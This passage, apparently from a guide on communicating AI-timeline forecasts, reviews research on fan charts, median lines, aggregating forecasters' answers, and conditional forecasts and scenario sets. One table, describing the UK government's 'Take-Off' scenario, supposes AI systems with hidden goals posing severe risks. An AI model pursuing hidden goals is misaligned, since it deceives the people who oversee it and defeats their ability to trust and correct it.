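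A forecaster can turn a fan chart into a cumulative curve by choosing a threshold. Suppose the milestone is a time horizon of 160 hours, or four 40-hour weeks. Reaching it from 27 hours takes 2.57 doublings, which is 7.7 months if the horizon doubles every 3 months, 9.2 months if it doubles every 3.6, and 12.8 months if it doubles every 5. The cumulative curve for this milestone therefore passes through 10% after 7.7 months, 50% after 9.2 and 90% after 12.8. On the fan chart, these are the points where a horizontal line at 160 hours meets the top edge, the median and the bottom edge.

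The shortcut works because the horizon only rises in this example. Inflation can cross a threshold and fall back, and the bands don't show which paths crossed it earlier. For a quantity like that, the forecaster has to record when each simulated path first crosses the threshold.

### Whether to draw the central line

A central line saves readers from having to work out the median of a band, but they may then look at little else. Mulder, Williams and colleagues (2023) provide the most direct evidence in *Understanding representations of uncertainty, an eye-tracking study*. They recorded where 65 students at the University of Reading looked while reading forecasts of ice thickness. They chose ice because the students were unlikely to have expectations about it.

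The students had to send a shipment across an icy strait. A small ship cost £1,000 and could break ice up to 1 metre thick, while a large ship cost £5,000 and could break thicker ice. Choosing the small ship when the ice was too thick cost another £8,000. Each student saw 21 forecasts, which gave a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of ice more than a metre thick. Some forecasts were a single line. The others were fan plots, box plots or spaghetti plots, which draw each simulated run as a separate line. Each of these three types was shown with and without a median line. For each forecast, the students chose a ship and gave their best guess of the ice thickness, as well as a maximum and a minimum.

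When a chart had a median line, the students' gaze was closer to it, whatever the chart type or level of risk. They kept looking at it even when asked about the maximum, for which the median is of little use. The line made them quicker to choose a ship and give a best guess, but slower to give a maximum. Their best guesses were also closer to the median when the line was there.

The same researchers had earlier run the survey without eye tracking, on a mixture of experts and non-experts. According to the 2023 paper, the line pulled both groups' best guesses towards it and led non-experts to underestimate the extremes. The effect on best guesses appeared again among the students, but the effect on extremes did not, since their stated maximum was about the same with and without the line. The evidence that a central line attracts people's eyes and best guesses is therefore firmer than the evidence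 that it makes them underestimate the extremes.

*Understanding representations of uncertainty, an eye-tracking study* (Williams, Mulder and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper on the same 65 students, reports that they spent less time looking at a graph when it had a median line, about 1.9 seconds per viewing period against 2.1. But the paper's summary table lists that difference as non-significant, so it is weak support. The abstract also says the line led to more rational decisions, but the results compare decision accuracy only by the students' subject and the level of risk. The paper therefore does not show that a median line improves decisions.

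Students also misread the edges of these charts. The box plot's whisker ended at the 90th percentile, so the maximum possible thickness was higher, but students placed it between the top of the box (the 75th percentile) and the end of the whisker. They spent about 8% of their time on the box plot's key, compared with 17% for the fan plot, and took about twice as long to first look at it. Mulder and colleagues conclude that students largely understood the extremes of the fan plot, but its top edge was also the 90th percentile, and students gave a maximum clearly above it only in the 30% forecasts. In the other two, they treated the edge as roughly the limit, which the earlier sample had not done. Readers of the METR fan might likewise take 432 hours as a ceiling, although the forecaster sees a 10% chance of more.

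Fan charts may also make the uncertainty look smaller than other charts do. Mulder, Lickiss and colleagues (2020), in *Designing environmental uncertainty information for experts and non-experts*, analysed how 138 people in the earlier survey responded to charts without a median line. People inferred the widest range from spaghetti plots, then box plots, then fan plots. The spaghetti plots did show a wider range, because they included the highest and lowest runs. But people inferred less uncertainty from the fan plots than from the box plots, even though both showed the same percentiles. The type of chart made no consistent difference to which ship people chose.

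Readers can anchor on an extreme value as well as a central one. Mulder and colleagues cite an experiment in which professional weather forecasters predicted higher wind speeds after seeing the maximum possible speeds than after seeing the medians. They also cite research on the US National Hurricane Center's map of a storm's likely path, in which a line down the middle of the cone distracted people from the other possible paths. Removing the median from a chart of an AI forecast and labelling only the top edge might just give readers a different number to fix on.

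### How large the effect of a central mark is

The eye-tracking study shows where people look but gives little evidence of how much their judgements suffer. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) measured this with 622 people recruited online in *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions*. Participants ran an imaginary sports team and saw distributions of its predicted score with and without a new player. They estimated how many times out of 100 the team would score more with the player, then decided whether to pay an imaginary $1 million for the player to improve their chance of an award worth $3.17 million.

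Each participant saw one of four types of chart: 95% intervals, density curves, animations that showed one possible outcome after another, or quantile dotplots. A quantile dotplot stacks dots that each represent an equal share of the probability, here 5%. In half of the trials, the charts also had lines marking the means.

Adding the means increased the error in people's estimates by 0.8 percentage points on average when the distributions were narrow. When they were wide, it increased the error by 0.3 points for the animations but reduced it by about 1.5 points for intervals and 1 point for density curves. The choice of chart had a much larger effect. Without means, the average error was 8.6 points for quantile dotplots and 14.8 for intervals.

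The effect on decisions was somewhat larger. With narrow distributions and no means, people bought the player only when the chance of winning was 0.6 percentage points higher than the optimal threshold, and adding means increased that bias by about 1.7 points. With wide distributions and no means, they bought when the chance was still 9.5 points below the threshold, and adding means increased that bias by about 2.1 points.

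Kale and colleagues call these biases small, and mostly negligible for the estimates, but think the experiment probably understates them. Many participants already compared the middles of the distributions without any help. Of the 442 people who gave a usable description of their method, 62% judged by how far apart the distributions were and didn't mention their spread, and only 8% said they took the spread into account. Marking the mean made it much more noticeable only in the animations, since a symmetrical density curve or dotplot already peaks there.

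Removing the line doesn't stop people from looking for it. Of the 67 people who saw the means first and relied on them, 44 tried to work out where the means were after they were removed. Readers who did the same with the METR fan would come close to the median, since the middle of the band after a year is 287 hours and the median is 272. Readers of the lopsided arrival forecast would be much further off. Kale and colleagues tested only symmetrical distributions, so the small effects they found are a poor guide to how a central mark affects readers of a lopsided forecast.

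A cumulative curve also has a central line if the designer draws a dotted line from 50% across to the curve and down to a year. Mulder and colleagues expect other kinds of average or centre line to attract the eye much as their median line did. A designer who wants readers to look at the whole curve could draw the same kind of line at 25%, 50% and 75%, or use only a plain grid. No experiment has tested either version.

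### What readers get from six formats

McMahon and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons in Part I of their Bank of England paper. They recruited 300 people representative of the British public and 75 experts, including economics PhD students, financial journalists and central bank staff. Each person answered questions about inflation forecasts for invented economies, with a different format each time, and earned a bonus for correct answers. Between 138 and 164 members of the public saw each of the six formats.

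Every format covered three future periods. The point forecast was a single line. The fan chart had a central line with a 70% band and a 90% band. The range chart had a central line between two dotted lines that enclosed 99% of the probability. The box-and-whisker chart had a box covering 50% of the probability and whiskers covering 99%. The dot plot showed nine experts' single best forecasts. The speedometer was a dial with a needle at the most likely value and a printed probability for each coloured zone.

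The table gives the estimated share of the public who answered three of the questions correctly.

| Format | Most likely value | Values near the forecast are likelier than distant ones | Probability that inflation falls in a given range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | 80% | 54% | under 1% |
| Fan chart | 79% | 68% | 50% |
| Range | 81% | 60% | 17% |
| Dot plot | 78% | 60% | under 1% |
| Box and whisker | 74% | 59% | 42% |
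| Speedometer | 86% | 65% | 42% |

About 80% of the public could identify the most likely value in each format, with no statistically significant differences between formats. More than 95% of the experts could do so. A fan chart can therefore help a central bank communicate uncertainty without obscuring its main forecast, but it may not help an AI forecaster who wants to make the central figure less prominent. McMahon and colleagues didn't test a fan without its central line, so their results can't show whether removing it would help.

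The fan chart's biggest advantage was in the last column, where it raised the share of correct answers by 50 percentage points compared with the point forecast. Almost no one answered correctly from the point forecast, because it has no probabilities to read, so the fan chart's own score is more useful than the difference between the two. Only half of the public could read a probability from the fan chart, compared with about 80% of experts, even though the text above the chart explained that the two bands covered 70% and 90%.

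Point forecasts gave many people a false sense of certainty. Half of the public correctly said they couldn't tell how much uncertainty the point forecast chart showed, but the other half thought it showed little. The fan chart raised the public's average rating of the uncertainty by about half a point on a five-point scale.

The fan chart made no difference on another question, which asked participants to complete a sentence about inflation over the forecast period with options such as "will definitely increase" and "is most likely to increase". About 70% of the public chose a correct wording that expressed uncertainty after seeing a point forecast, and 68% did after seeing a fan chart. Some of the people who called the fan chart uncertain must still have described its direction as definite or failed to work out the direction.

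Dot plots did badly. They show how far forecasters disagree about the most likely value, which can be much less than the uncertainty each forecaster has about the outcome. Nine forecasters could all put their dot at 3% while each thought anything from 0% to 6% was possible. Many people took the dots as a sign of low uncertainty. More than three-quarters of the public gave a specific probability for a range, although the chart contained no such information. Nearly all the experts recognised that this information was missing, but some also misjudged how much uncertainty the dots showed.

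McMahon and colleagues prefer fan charts overall, partly because people liked them. On a scale from 1 (very difficult to understand) to 7 (very easy), the public gave point forecasts an average of 4.9, fan charts 4.1 and speedometers 3.3. Experts gave them 6.2, 5.8 and 3.4. The public's combined accuracy scores were slightly higher for the speedometer than for the fan chart. The ratings matter to a publisher whose readers will look at a forecast for a few seconds, but they measure how easy people found a chart rather than whether they read it correctly.

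### Bernanke's case against fan charts

Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting in 2024 and recommended that the Bank stop publishing its fan charts, though he still wanted it to communicate uncertainty. He thought the charts "conveyed little useful information" beyond what the Bank could tell people more directly. The review started a debate about whether to abandon fan charts, and in July 2026 McMahon and colleagues, one of whom works at the Bank, described that debate as ongoing.

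They reply that the public understands fan charts reasonably well and learns things from them that a point forecast can't convey. They draw a further argument for keeping the charts from the second part of their study, on how people react when a forecast turns out wrong. They conclude that a central bank should not drop a format people understand without a suitable replacement, and that banks with a long record of fan charts probably gain from continuing. They accept that other formats could work at other banks.

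The experiment didn't test the alternative Bernanke had in mind, so these results don't refute him. All six formats were pictures rather than plain sentences such as "there is a 90% chance that inflation will be between 1% and 4%". Such a sentence would have stated the probability that half of the public failed to get from the fan chart. In the weather experiments described earlier, people also understood an interval better in text than as a small graphic. McMahon and colleagues think words may lack the visual impact that helps people learn how uncertain a forecast is, but they leave that for future research. The published version of the study also leaves out scenarios, another possible replacement for fan charts.

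A sentence usually covers one interval at one date, while a fan chart can cover several intervals at every date. Someone publishing the METR projection could print both, with a sentence under the chart such as "We see an 80% chance that the time horizon in November 2027 will be between 142 and 432 hours, and a 10% chance that it will be longer." The last clause would make it clear that the time horizon could exceed the fan's top edge. A publisher of AI forecasts has less reason than the Bank to stick with fan charts, because few of its readers will have learned to read them from earlier editions.

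## Showing many forecasters' answers side by side

A fan chart or cumulative curve usually shows one person's or one model's forecast. When many people forecast the same milestone, a chart can show how unsure each forecaster is, how much the forecasters disagree, or both. A histogram of medians, with a bar for each year and one unit of height per forecaster, shows only the disagreement. The August 2026 medians of Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland would be close together on such a histogram, and their very different late tails would not appear. The dot plots in the Bank of England experiment had the same fault.

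A histogram works better for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a milestone will arrive before 2030. Each forecaster's whole forecast is a single probability, so the histogram leaves out only who gave which answer.

### An average that neither forecaster believes

Suppose one forecaster spreads the probability of an AI milestone evenly over 2027 to 2030, and another spreads it evenly over 2041 to 2050. Their medians are the end of 2028 and the end of 2045. The average of the two medians is mid-2037, when neither forecaster gives the milestone any chance of happening.

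Publishing a range as well may not help, depending on how the publisher combines the forecasts. One method averages the two dates at each percentile. Another averages the two cumulative probabilities at each date.

| Forecast | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | May 2027 | end of 2028 | August 2030 |
| Second forecaster | end of 2041 | end of 2045 | end of 2049 |
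| Average of the dates | September 2034 | mid-2037 | April 2040 |
| Average of the probabilities | October 2027 | any date from the end of 2030 to the end of 2040 | end of 2048 |

Averaging the dates produces a forecast spread evenly over 2034 to 2040, years that both forecasters rule out, yet it looks like a reasonable forecast with moderate uncertainty. Averaging the probabilities keeps both groups of dates, so the combined cumulative curve rises to 50% by the end of 2030, stays flat for ten years and then rises again.

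Because of the flat stretch, the combined forecast has no unique median, though software will usually report one anyway. Adding a third forecaster who agreed with the first would put the median at the end of 2029, while adding one who agreed with the second would put it in mid-2043. One person's answer could therefore move the headline median by more than 13 years.

Readers can't see the disagreement from the width of the combined forecast either. Its variance, a standard measure of spread, equals the average of the forecasters' own variances plus the variance of their means. Here the first part is about 4.8 and the second about 72.3 (in squared years), so disagreement accounts for 94% of the total. Two forecasters who both spread their probability evenly over the same 30 years or so would give the same total without disagreeing at all. Plotting both forecasts in the original example would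 show the difference immediately, as two blocks with a ten-year gap between them.

### Metaculus's combined curve

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, an online platform that combines their answers into a "Community Prediction". Its two main questions about AGI are when someone will publicly announce the first "weakly general" AI system and the first general one. Metaculus listed these community forecasts in the second half of 2026.

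| Question | Forecasters | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | about 1,800 | 23 September 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 1 November 2029 |
| General AI | about 1,900 | 26 March 2028 | 8 November 2030 | October 2036 |

The list of questions shows the median first, to the exact day, followed by the range in brackets. The range has no label there, so a newcomer could easily take October 2036 as the latest plausible date, even though the community sees a 1 in 4 chance that general AI will arrive later.

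An older headline in The Decoder, *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, left out even more. The community's median date for weakly general AI was January 2026, but the headline said only "by 2026" and replaced "weakly general" with "human-like". The article did report that the median had been October 2042 only about a year earlier, which gave readers a reason not to rely on the new date.

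The question page shows a density curve for the whole community, with vertical lines at the median and the 25th and 75th percentiles, and visitors can switch to a cumulative curve. But a single curve for 1,900 people mixes each forecaster's uncertainty with the disagreement among them. Forecasters who were all unsure could produce the same curve as several confident groups that each expected a different date.

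To calculate the community forecast, Metaculus orders each person's most recent forecast from oldest to newest and gives forecast number *n* a weight proportional to *e*^√*n*, so newer forecasts count for more. On a date question, it combines the weighted distributions and takes the median of the result. If all 1,900 forecasts were still active, the newest 60 or so would carry half the weight. The median can therefore respond quickly to news, but it depends mostly on far fewer than 1,900 people.

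Metaculus also withdraws a forecast automatically once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed, unless the forecaster updates or reaffirms it or has changed that setting. For a question open for 50 years, that is five years, a long time in AI. The platform used to publish a second aggregate that gave more weight to people with better track records, but retired it in November 2024. That aggregate was only slightly more accurate than the community forecast on questions resolved in 2021.

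Metaculus's help page contains an example of the two-forecaster problem. To explain withdrawals, it describes three invented forecasters who give an event an 80%, 60% and 20% chance. When the forecaster who said 60% withdraws, the community forecast becomes 50%, which neither remaining forecaster believes.

### Surveys, overlays and expert panels

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023, asking when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their chart shows individual researchers' cumulative curves as thin lines and each year's aggregate as a thick one. Readers can see how gradually each thin line rises and how widely the lines differ.

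The thick line, which shows the average, is easier to misread. Suppose 50 researchers are each certain of a different year between 2030 and 2079. Each thin line is a vertical step, but the average rises smoothly by 2 percentage points a year. Someone who looked only at the average would conclude that the researchers were very unsure, when each of them was certain. If the thick line attracts the eye as the median line did in the ice-thickness experiment, many readers will look mainly at the average, though nobody has tested that on these survey charts.

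With only a few forecasters, a designer can overlay their full distributions. A 2023 chart did this for forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil (a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI) of when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but all three distributions had long tails toward later dates, and the transparent shading showed that they overlapped a great deal. Showing only the three medians would have made the disagreement look much sharper. By 2026 Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later and Erdil's earlier.

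An overlay like this becomes unreadable with more than a handful of people, so someone has to choose whom to include. Three people who represent different views can show what those views are, but not how many experts hold each one.

A panel gives a better idea of that. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, the panel whose 2050 median for AGI appeared at the start. It includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Experts take it seriously, spending a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The 2050 figure comes from the eighth survey, which the institute ran in April and May 2026 and reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Quoting 2050 alone hides how unsure the panelists were and how much they disagreed.

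LEAP also shows how easily people confuse disagreement with probability. One early question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description as the best match at the end of 2030. An answer of 30% for rapid progress means that the forecaster expects 30% of the panel to choose that description, not that rapid progress has a 30% chance of happening. Someone certain that progress will be moderate could still give that answer. After critics objected to how the institute had presented these answers, it revised its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

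A histogram of one group's forecasts leaves out the disagreement between groups, so the choice of group can matter more than the choice of chart. The Metaculus and LEAP medians for AGI are about 20 years apart, partly because the two define AGI differently. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five groups of experts and finds that all of them have shortened their estimates in recent years, but none looks especially reliable.

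### How people combine conflicting forecasts

Readers who are shown several forecasts may not keep them all in mind. Sarma, Hedayati and Kay (2025), in *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems*, asked people to decide whether to send blankets to alpacas in Peru on cold nights. Blankets cost $1,000 from an imaginary budget, and a freezing night without them cost $5,000, so sending them was worthwhile if the chance of freezing was at least 20%.

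In the first experiment, 156 people saw forecasts from seven agencies that disagreed about the temperature. About half saw seven evenly spaced cumulative curves. The others saw only a p-box, which is the area between the two outermost curves. Sarma and colleagues then estimated how much weight people gave to the coldest and warmest forecasts.

The format made almost no difference to people's decisions. In both groups, people acted as if they gave about three-quarters of the weight to the coldest forecast and a quarter to the warmest. If the agencies' chances of freezing ranged from 10% to 50%, this would mean acting on a 40% chance instead of the 30% midpoint. The two groups described their methods differently, though. With the p-box, 32 of 76 people said they mainly used the coldest curve. With all seven curves, 20 of 80 said this, and 33 said they used the average or went with the majority.

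The second experiment, with 142 people, showed 20 curves, of which 19 were bunched at one end and one stood apart.

| Position of the odd curve | Weight people gave the coldest forecast | Weight if they had averaged the other 19 and ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| Warmest | 86% | 83% |
| Coldest | 36% | 15% |

People largely ignored an outlying warm forecast. They also discounted an outlying cold one, but it still influenced them somewhat, presumably because cold was the costly outcome. When they described their methods, 81 of the 142 people said they had used the middle of the forecasts or the majority.

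So people tended to reduce the set to something like a single forecast, but which one depended on how the curves were arranged and which outcome was worse. If an AI chart showed 19 curves near 2030 and one near 2060, readers would probably discount the late one. That would be reasonable if the 19 forecasters had worked independently, but less so if they had mostly read each other's work. AI forecasts also lack an agreed worst case, because someone preparing for dangerous AI may fear an early date, while an investor who has paid for data centres may fear a late one.

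Sarma and colleagues suggest p-boxes for designers who don't want a cluster of forecasts to influence decisions. A p-box would be a poor choice for the two forecasters with a ten-year gap between their forecasts, because readers couldn't see that both rule out 2037. A curve that rose entirely during that year would fit inside the box. The box would fairly show their disagreement about the end of 2035, when it would cover every probability from 0% to 100%.

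### Whether the first forecast sticks

Several forecasts on one page still have an order, and readers might anchor on the first. In *Effects of Forecast Order, Cost, and Risk on Decision Making*, Matzen, Stites and colleagues tested this with 192 people recruited online. Participants managed an imaginary power line in an area with a high fire risk. They had to switch it off if they thought the wind would exceed 50 miles per hour. Switching it off had a small cost, and leaving it on in a stronger wind had a penalty five times as large.

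Each round started with one wind forecast on a graph, and participants could add up to 19 more by clicking a button. Some saw the highest forecast first, some the lowest, some the one closest to the average, and some a random one. Extra forecasts were free for most groups but cost a cent each for three.

When the extra forecasts were free, people typically looked at five or six, and the order had no significant effect on their decisions. When extra forecasts cost a cent, people looked at far fewer and often decided after seeing only the first. In that case, people who saw the lowest forecast first switched the line off less often than those who saw the highest or a random one first, even though one more click would have shown them the other end of the range.

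Relying on the first forecast lost people money. In the group that paid for forecasts and saw the lowest first, people who rarely asked for more left the line on in 69% of the rounds when the wind exceeded the limit, and their average bonus was minus 15 cents. The others left it on in 34% of such rounds and earned an average bonus of 81 cents. Only 19 of the 144 people who saw forecasts in a fixed order described that order correctly.

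This suggests putting different AI forecasts where readers will see them without effort. A newspaper reader who sees "2030" and would have to find another website to learn about 2050 is more like the people who had to pay for forecasts. But Matzen and colleagues measured decisions to switch off a power line, not best guesses, so the free forecasts may have improved people's decisions while leaving their estimates near the first number. Everyone who saw the forecasts in a fixed order had also seen the full range by the third, which may have weakened any effect of the first.

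### Whether the community figure pulls forecasters towards it

Forecasters who see the community's answer before giving their own may move towards it, and the display will then show less disagreement than it otherwise would. Metaculus hides the community forecast for a while after a question opens, so that the first forecasts don't get too much weight by biasing later ones. Users can also hide it in their settings.

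Critics have argued that Metaculus's points system rewarded people for copying the median. Dillon, in *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?*, looked for signs of this in yes-or-no questions that resolved within a year. If newcomers mostly copied the median, the range covering the middle half of forecasts should narrow as more people joined. That range was 22 percentage points with four forecasters and 21 with 32. The median also moved by about 7 points on average as questions went from 16 to 32 forecasters.

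This is evidence against heavy copying, but it can't rule out a constant influence that affects early and late forecasters equally. A commenter on Dillon's analysis found that people chose the median more often than expected, even after allowing for their strong preference for multiples of 5. They may have copied it or reached the same answer independently. To find out which, Metaculus would have to show the community forecast to a random half of new forecasters and hide it from the rest.

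The AGI questions may be more vulnerable than the ones Dillon studied, because forecasters have less evidence of their own and may wait years to learn whether they were right. Metaculus already had a community forecast for weakly general AI in early 2020, so the period when it was hidden ended long ago. New forecasters see the community's date before entering their own, unless they have chosen to hide it. Someone starting a new panel can avoid this by collecting everyone's first answers before showing any of them.

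## Splitting a forecast by conditions and scenarios

Putting forecasts side by side shows how much they differ, but not why. Two people may expect the same milestone in different years only because one of them thinks governments will slow AI down. A conditional forecast makes such reasons explicit. It is a probability or distribution that holds only if a stated condition is met, such as "70% by the end of 2031 if nobody deliberately slows AI development". A scenario describes one possible course of events, with or without a probability.

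### The invented forecast with and without a slowdown

Suppose the forecaster behind the invented forecast sees a 60% chance of no deliberate slowdown. They give the milestone a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2031 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one. The overall probability is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.42 + 0.08, or 50%, as before. They can split the probabilities for the other dates in the same way.

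| By the end of | If there is no slowdown (60% likely) | If there is a slowdown (40% likely) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 16% | 1% | 10% |
| 2028 | 40% | 2.5% | 25% |
| 2031 | 70% | 20% | 50% |
| 2040 | 85% | 60% | 75% |
| 2060 | 94% | 84% | 90% |

If the probability is spread evenly between rows, the median is the end of 2029 without a slowdown and autumn 2038 with one. The overall median, the end of 2031, describes neither case well. The forecaster can find it by taking the weighted average of the two cases' probabilities at each date, whereas averaging the two medians would wrongly give mid-2033.

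The split lets readers keep the forecaster's technical judgement and replace the political one, which they couldn't do from the median alone. The forecaster's probabilities for the end of 2031 are 70% without a slowdown and 20% with one, so a reader who puts the chance of no slowdown at 90% gets 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 65%. A reader who puts it at only 20% gets 30%.

The condition in a conditional forecast needs a definition and a date. A "slowdown" could be a treaty, a law in one country or a pause at one company. If it could begin at any time before 2031, the forecast milestone might arrive first, and it would be unclear whether to count that outcome under "slowdown" or "no slowdown". The condition "The United States and China agree by mid-2027 to limit the computing power used to train AI" would largely avoid both problems.

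The 50-point gap between the columns is not necessarily the effect of a slowdown, though readers may also take it that way. Governments might agree to a slowdown mainly because AI was advancing alarmingly fast. The 20% would then already allow for that faster progress, and the agreement itself would lower the probability by more than 50 points. If they agreed mainly because companies had hit technical trouble and had little to lose, the agreement would lower it by less than 50 points. Readers can use the forecast to judge what to expect if they learn that a slowdown has happened, but not how much causing one would change the probability.

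### Conditional questions in practice

Metaculus has a format for this called a conditional pair. It links two questions, here whether there will be a slowdown and whether the milestone will arrive by the end of 2031. Forecasters give two probabilities for the milestone, one if there is a slowdown and one if there isn't. Once the slowdown question resolves, Metaculus annuls the branch that didn't happen, so a forecast under an unlikely condition will probably never be scored. This gives readers less chance to learn whether the people making such forecasts are good at it.

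Conditional questions can also show where forecasters disagree. In a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters for the probability that AI progress would triple in speed, meaning that some two-year period before 2029 would see as much growth in "effective compute" as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms.

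| | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 20% | 8% |
| If AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition reduced the gap between the groups from 12 percentage points to 2.5. A single forecaster who gave the superforecasters' median answers, 8% without the condition and 18% with it, could give the condition a probability of at most 44% (0.08 ÷ 0.18), since a higher probability would push the unconditional forecast above 8%. So the superforecasters' doubts seem to have been partly about whether AI would get that good at research. The evidence for this is weak, because the groups were so small and the two medians may come from different people.

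Another condition, that AI beat human scores on a set of day-long research tasks, barely changed the forecasts, because many participants already expected this by 2027 and a nearly certain condition adds little information. Experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about extreme events in society, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, even when they assumed that progress had tripled in speed. Without any condition, the experts' median forecast was above 18% for each of these events and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%.

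A larger study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), used the same method for the US economy. It described three scenarios for what AI might be able to do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses every freelance software engineer, and robots can help in any home or factory. Respondents gave the probability that each scenario would fit best, then forecast the economy overall and under each scenario.

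The table shows the answers of the study's 69 economists. The probabilities come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary with the same title as the paper. The growth figures by scenario come from Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, and the participation figures from InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*.

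| AI progress by 2030 | Average probability | Median annual GDP growth, 2050 | Median share of adults in the labour force, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | 2.0% | 59.2% |
| Moderate | 47% | 2.8% | 57.0% |
| Rapid | 14% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| No condition | | 2.5% | about 58% |

Weighting the three growth figures by their probabilities gives about 2.6%, and doing the same for the labour force gives 57.6%. Both are close to the unconditional forecasts. This is a useful way to check whether people's conditional and overall forecasts are consistent, but it is rough here because it combines average probabilities with median forecasts.

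### How the condition gets lost

A reporter who writes "70% by 2031" about the invented forecast still reduces it to one number, and a less accurate one, since the forecaster's overall probability is 50%. Reporters may be tempted to quote conditional figures because the extreme conditions produce the most striking numbers. The economists' 3.5% growth figure is more newsworthy than their 2.5%, but it applies only in a scenario they gave a 14% chance.

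The layout of a summary can make it easy to mistake one scenario's figure for the overall forecast. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) reposted a summary from the study's own team, in which the condition of extremely rapid progress appears once, before three bulleted results. Anyone who copies only the bullet about 3.5% growth omits the condition. Morningstar gave the growth figure for each of the three scenarios, which makes the mistake much harder.

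The 3.5% growth forecast for the rapid scenario is still only a median. The economists' 80% interval for growth in that scenario ran from 1.0% to 7.0%, a spread of 6 percentage points, while the medians of the slow and rapid scenarios are only 1.5 points apart. InvestmentNews charted labour force participation with one line per scenario but drew an uncertainty band around only the rapid line. Readers could reasonably conclude that the economists were sure what would happen in the slow and moderate scenarios.

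A summary can also keep a forecast's condition but leave out which group made the forecast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, gives METR's unconditional figures of 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters. It then states that "forecasters' estimates increased to 18%" if AI outperforms people on month-long projects. Only the superforecasters' estimate rose to 18%, while the experts' estimate was already higher and hardly changed.

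The safest wording puts the condition, its probability and the result in one sentence: "If nobody slows AI down, which we think is 60% likely, there is a 70% chance that the milestone will arrive by the end of 2031." The overall probability of 50% should come straight after it. A reporter could still cut the sentence, but only deliberately.

### How a scenario set is built

A table of probabilities becomes hard to follow with three or four conditions. One yes-or-no question, such as whether there is a slowdown, gives two columns, and five such questions give 32. Scenario writers therefore choose a few combinations and describe each as a story.

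The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes how the office developed its first set of scenarios in 2023. The team picked five "critical uncertainties", factors that were both very important and very hard to predict. For each, they defined two plausible extremes for 2030, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. They compared every outcome with every other and removed combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, leaving 13. Experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, and the team wrote a full account of each.

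The updated set, from June 2026, has six uncertainties: AI capability, who has access to the best models, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation. The original set had treated job losses as part of adoption, but the office separated them because how widely people use AI is a different question from how it affects employment. Two extremes for each uncertainty would give 64 combinations, and the office again published five scenarios.

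| Scenario | AI's mental abilities by 2030 | Jobs and growth | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of tasks | Little growth from AI, job losses in certain roles | Most harms contained |
| Open Frontier | Better than people at a minority of tasks | Modest growth, considerable job losses | Many harms not contained |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most people at most tasks | Economic boom, many new roles | Mostly secure |
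| Transformation Economy | Equal to most people at most tasks | Widespread job losses, profits go abroad | Generally safe |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all tasks | Strong growth, widespread job losses | AI systems with hidden goals pose severe risks |

The OECD's scenarios differ only in the speed of AI progress. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They are based on a research review and interviews with nine experts, and a larger expert group checked the results. Each scenario has a historical comparison. For stalling progress, it is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off. For accelerating progress, it is the falling cost of DNA sequencing.

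To make the stories concrete, they extrapolated METR's time horizons. For software engineering they started from 137 minutes, doubling every seven months.

| Scenario | What happens to the doubling time | Length of software task in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | One more doubling, then no growth | About 4.6 hours |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
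| Progress continues | Stays at seven months | 24 days |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling is 10% faster than the last | Over a month |

A day in the paper means 24 hours of work, not an ordinary workday. The paper counts a month as 43,830 minutes, with no nights or weekends off. A 24-day task would therefore take someone who works 40 hours a week more than 14 weeks.

The "2030" in the title is also not a firm date. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% in the last row "relatively arbitrary" and calculate how other values would change the timing. If each doubling came 30% faster than the last, the accelerating scenario would arrive in 2027. At 3% it would arrive in 2034, and with no speeding up it would arrive in 2037. A reader who remembers only that AI might match people "by 2030" is remembering a date that Hobbs and colleagues chose in advance as the horizon for all four scenarios.

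A seemingly wide set of scenarios can still be too narrow. Even the accelerating path among the OECD's four extrapolations, starting from 137 minutes in autumn 2025, would have reached only about 10 hours by November 2026, when METR reported up to 27 hours. The comparison is rough because METR switched to harder tasks, and the OECD extrapolations were only illustrations. But someone who treated the four paths as the limits of what was possible would have been surprised within about a year.

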